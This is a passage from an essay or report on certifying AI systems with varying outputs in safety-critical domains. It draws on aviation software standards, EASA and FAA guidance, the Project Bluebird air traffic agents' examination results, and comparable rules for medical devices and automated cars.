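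Published safety cases reflect this difference between narrow and general systems. Paterson and colleagues describe a complete machine-learning safety argument for a wildfire alert system with only two hazards to control: missing a real fire and reporting a false one. They also cite a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies from a search that ended in August 2025. For advanced general-purpose models, the work they compare with their own consists of guidance, a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, a proposal for keeping cases up to date, and a sketch of a case based on controls around a model. These are useful starting points, but a company that wants to deploy such a model still has to write the case for its own use, starting by deciding which outcomes would be unacceptable there.

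## What have regulators and operators required in practice?

Aviation regulators decide whether a company's evidence is good enough, and they wrote their software rules before they took an interest in neural networks. None of the main rules requires a system to repeat its outputs exactly, although some implicitly rely on repeatability.

### Conventional aviation software

Developers normally follow the standard DO-178C to get airborne software certified. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to how bad a failure would be. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, from 71 at level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to none at level E.

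Most of the objectives concern requirements and tests. Developers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers only if the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the throttle is idle. Three tests are enough to show this: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

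None of the standard's objectives bans varying outputs. A requirement can allow a range, such as a cabin pressure within 2% of a set value, and any result in that range passes. But three tests of the spoiler rule are convincing only because the program will do the same thing next time. Developers also have to show that the program always finishes its calculations in time and that parts running simultaneously can't corrupt each other's data, because such corruption is a common cause of unrepeatable faults. The standard mainly governs the development process, and meeting it doesn't establish a numerical failure rate for the software.

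Regulators had to decide what "deterministic" means for the tools that engineers use to write and check software. Under the previous version, DO-178B, a developer could rely on such a tool only if it produced the same output from the same input in the same environment. In Order 8110.49 (2003), the FAA told its staff that people often read this condition too strictly. A tool could count as deterministic if its users showed that every possible variation in its output was correct, such as when a diagram editor saved the same diagram with its entries in a different order. The strict reading still applied to any tool that affected the final program on the aircraft.

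The FAA accepted the every-output claim for a limited purpose two decades ago. Applying DO-178C to a neural network is harder for a different reason. The code is mostly a short series of multiplications and additions, so a single test picture can run nearly every line, but the behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

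EASA tried to fill this gap with a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It lists objectives for companies that want approval for a learned system, and several of them concern some kind of variation:

| Objective | Wording | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Changes in the training data, random starting weights |
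| LM-12 | "verification of the stability of the trained model" | Small changes in the input, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Snow, fog, unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| IMP-06 | Conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | Moving the model to the aircraft's own computer |

Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 require a company to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted model. Reproducibility also appears in the record-keeping objective, CM-01, which requires a company to keep its data sets and tools under version control.

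None of these objectives deals directly with a system that gives two different outputs for exactly the same input. EASA's definition of a stable model shows why:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If two inputs x and x′ are closer together than δ, the outputs must be closer together than ε. The notation f(x) assumes that each input has only one output, so a pair of identical inputs passes automatically. For a system that samples, the definition would need to include the random draws s and s′:

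‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′, s′) − f(x, s)‖ < ε for every s and s′

This version limits run-to-run variation, but it may limit variation in the wrong quantity. In the crossing example, "delay A by 54 seconds" and "delay B by 54 seconds" are very different outputs, so a system that alternated between them would fail. If f is instead the closest distance between the aircraft, both plans give 5.09 miles and the difference is zero. A company with a varying system should therefore ask the regulator early which quantity must be stable.

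EASA also mentions hardware. Graphics processors can have "non-deterministic pipelining", which existing guidance doesn't cover, and EASA expects to need specific guidance for them.

The performance targets for these objectives are often statistical. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, uses targets such as transcribing controllers' speech with at most 10% of words wrong. Such a target applies to the output and doesn't distinguish a wrong "good morning" from a wrong altitude.

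### Rules that are still being written

The concept paper isn't binding. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves advanced automation and large language models for later. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) found that air traffic management still had no detailed published standards for machine-learning models.

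The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems, whose weights stay fixed in use, from learning systems, which keep changing. A system with fixed weights would still count as learned even if it samples its outputs. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses.

Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports on the rollout of an AI tool for air traffic control at airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries.

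### Project Bluebird's copy of the airspace

Project Bluebird, a British research project run by NATS with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried to assess software much as people are assessed. The team built a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces real airspace and traffic, and then developed agents to control the simulated aircraft.

The twin covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. It uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher picks a sector for the agent to control, and the twin replays the traffic everywhere else from the records. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the simulator takes over its movement, because the recorded path shows only how the aircraft responded to the real controller.

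The simulator deliberately varies how aircraft fly, because two aircraft of the same type can descend quite differently depending on weight, airline procedures or the pilot's timing. Pepper and colleagues started with EUROCONTROL's standard physical model and replaced its figures for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn at random from patterns in past flights. They could also run the model without the randomness to get a single best prediction. For a week of descending Boeing 737-800s, its average error was 27% lower than the standard model's for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent, though the latter error was still 566 feet a minute.

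The agent has access to a wind forecast but not to the actual wind that moves the aircraft. Even an agent that always gives the same instruction in the same situation will therefore get different results. Pepper's team also stores the seeds the simulator uses to generate scenarios, so researchers can reproduce a scenario in which something went wrong.

### An examination for software

NATS trains new controllers on a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then examines them on exercises they haven't seen before. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt this course for software agents. The agents can practise on the same exercises as the trainees, and they don't see the examination exercises beforehand either.

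Instructors grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. The adapted version leaves out two other subjects, radio communication and "human factors", which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. A separate assessor reads all the reports and decides, without a fixed pass mark, whether each subject is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every subject. A small isolated error seldom leads to failure, but repeated errors may.

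Two agents have taken the examination. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts. Falcon optimises a plan by generating random variations and keeping the better ones. Neither is a neural network, although the project has also developed agents that learn by trial and error.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
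| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed. In January, Hawk let three aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level, one so far off that two other sectors were involved. The team then changed Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the exit level a fixed condition of every plan. It lost marks for controlling because it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly techniques trainees learn.

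In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the air navigation trade body CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. He attributes the agent's failure to processing power and considers its design sound. He may be right, but a controller has to keep up with the traffic to do the job.

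The safety results are the most useful for judging systems whose outputs vary. Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum distance, and the assessor noted that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. Hawk still lost marks for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, meaning that the aircraft might not have stayed apart if a pilot had responded slowly or the wind had changed. A regulator who checked only whether aircraft came too close would have given both agents full marks for safety.

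### What three exercises can show

Each agent took only three 30-minute exercises in each round. Even if an agent had passed all three, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing a similar exercise would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Falcon's random search might also produce a different plan on a second attempt at the same exercise, but the trials didn't measure this variation, and nobody has reported how often it would have changed Falcon's grade.

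More recently, the team asked controllers to comment while they watched Hawk and Falcon manage simulated traffic. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports that the controllers often judged the agents to fall short of good controlling. Hawk marked one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading long after a controller would have let it return to its own route.

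Neither decision was dangerous. But one controller said they became steadily more negative about an agent after it failed more than once to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Consistency didn't help for these controllers, because the agent kept doing something they considered poor practice.

### The trial with live traffic

The project also planned to test an agent on live traffic data in 2026. According to journalists Karp and Iannotta, flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, and the agent would send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers managed the sector above it.

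In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the live trial as an aim and said the ability to handle live data was being developed. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the trial has taken place. However, NATS (2026) announced that a platform based on the twin was used in autumn 2025 to help assess applicants for controller training.

Even a successful trial would be only limited evidence that the agent's plan would have worked in real traffic. Suppose the real controller turns an aircraft left and the agent turns its simulated copy right. Ten minutes later, the two are in different places, and the agent is managing traffic that exists only in the simulator. The trial would still be a good test of how the agent copes with incomplete live data.

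### People vary too

Air traffic controllers don't all solve a traffic problem in the same way. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, licenses them for competence and doesn't require their instructions to match, so it seems unfair to hold software to a stricter rule.

Bluebird's own data supports the first part. NATS had records of 32 runs of each practice exercise by trainee controllers, and Pepper and colleagues note that the sets of instructions differed between runs. Instructors also differ in how they grade the runs. Carvell's team showed each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents, to at least seven instructors. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59. Agreement was much better than chance but far from complete, and the instructors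 were about as consistent on agents as on people.

The same doctor can diagnose the same case differently on different occasions. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson, Frederick, Pepe and colleagues asked pathologists to diagnose the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The two diagnoses matched 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. As with language models, the diagnoses varied most in the cases that were hardest to decide.

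These findings are a good argument against the view that a safe system must always produce the same solution, but they aren't evidence that a particular varying system is safe. The pathologists' inconsistency on atypia is a problem for patients, and the same fault in a machine shouldn't be excused because pathologists have it too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The basic course is only part of a controller's training, which takes three years in full according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. Controllers must then qualify separately for each sector they work in. Examiners can also assume that a trainee has abilities the exercises don't test, for example that someone who can separate aircraft in Medway will notice if a pilot sounds confused. They have no reason to assume this about software that has passed the same exercises.

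Controllers are also held responsible for their decisions. They can explain a decision to investigators and can lose their licence over it, and knowing this probably makes most of them more careful. Software can't be held responsible in this way, so the responsibility has to fall on the company that built it or the one that operates it. This is a reason to require clear legal duties and good records, but not identical outputs.

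The difference in how failures spread seems more serious to me than either of these.

Suppose 5% of controllers would mishandle some rare traffic pattern, and it appears in 20 sectors on the same day. On average, one sector's controller mishandles it, and colleagues nearby can help. If copies of one agent control all 20 sectors and that agent mishandles the pattern, all 20 sectors have the problem at once. Sampling would spread the failures out only if the agent sometimes handled the pattern correctly.

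Colleagues also learn how to work with each other's habits. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers in two British operations rooms. Controllers used more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with experienced colleagues whose style they knew, and worked more formally and explicitly with newly qualified ones. A software update could change an agent's style overnight, and its colleagues would then have to learn the new style.

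Hawk's record is also short. Its two examinations lasted three hours in total, while British controllers handle as many as 8,000 aircraft a day. More testing can partly make up for this, because software can be examined far more often than a person. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could simulate the 300,000 hours in the earlier air traffic example in about 250 days. But an agent that struggles to plan in real time would take much longer, and the simulated hours would be only as realistic as the twin.

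Using agents could also weaken the skills of the human controllers they are compared with. Procter and Rouncefield point out that British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. If an agent controls traffic while a person watches, the operator must schedule those hours separately, or the person meant to take over in an emergency will be out of practice.

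### Medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Its advisers met in November 2024 to discuss devices based on generative AI, whose outputs can vary for the same input. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, which recommends testing performance in the patient groups that will use the device and planning how to monitor it after release. Neither this draft nor the FDA's guidance on planned updates makes identical outputs a general condition of approval.

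Under the FDA's guidance on planned updates, a company can describe in advance how it intends to change a model, how it will test each change and what the risks are. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application.

Road-vehicle rules come closest to defining an acceptable outcome and leaving the solution open. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. In its original 2020 version, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it, provided that the other vehicle keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision is more than

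v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres a second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres a second squared, and the second for a short delay. If the car is 10 metres a second faster, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car may brake gently at first or hard throughout, and it may do so differently on each run, as long as it doesn't hit the other vehicle. The regulation also includes checks on the manufacturer's safety processes, since no list of test situations could cover every road.

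Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This avoids comparing software with drunk or distracted drivers, but it leaves open how to measure safety. A fleet could have fewer accidents than careful drivers overall and still repeatedly fail to detect people in wheelchairs, so a regulator would need to look at who is harmed as well as how often.
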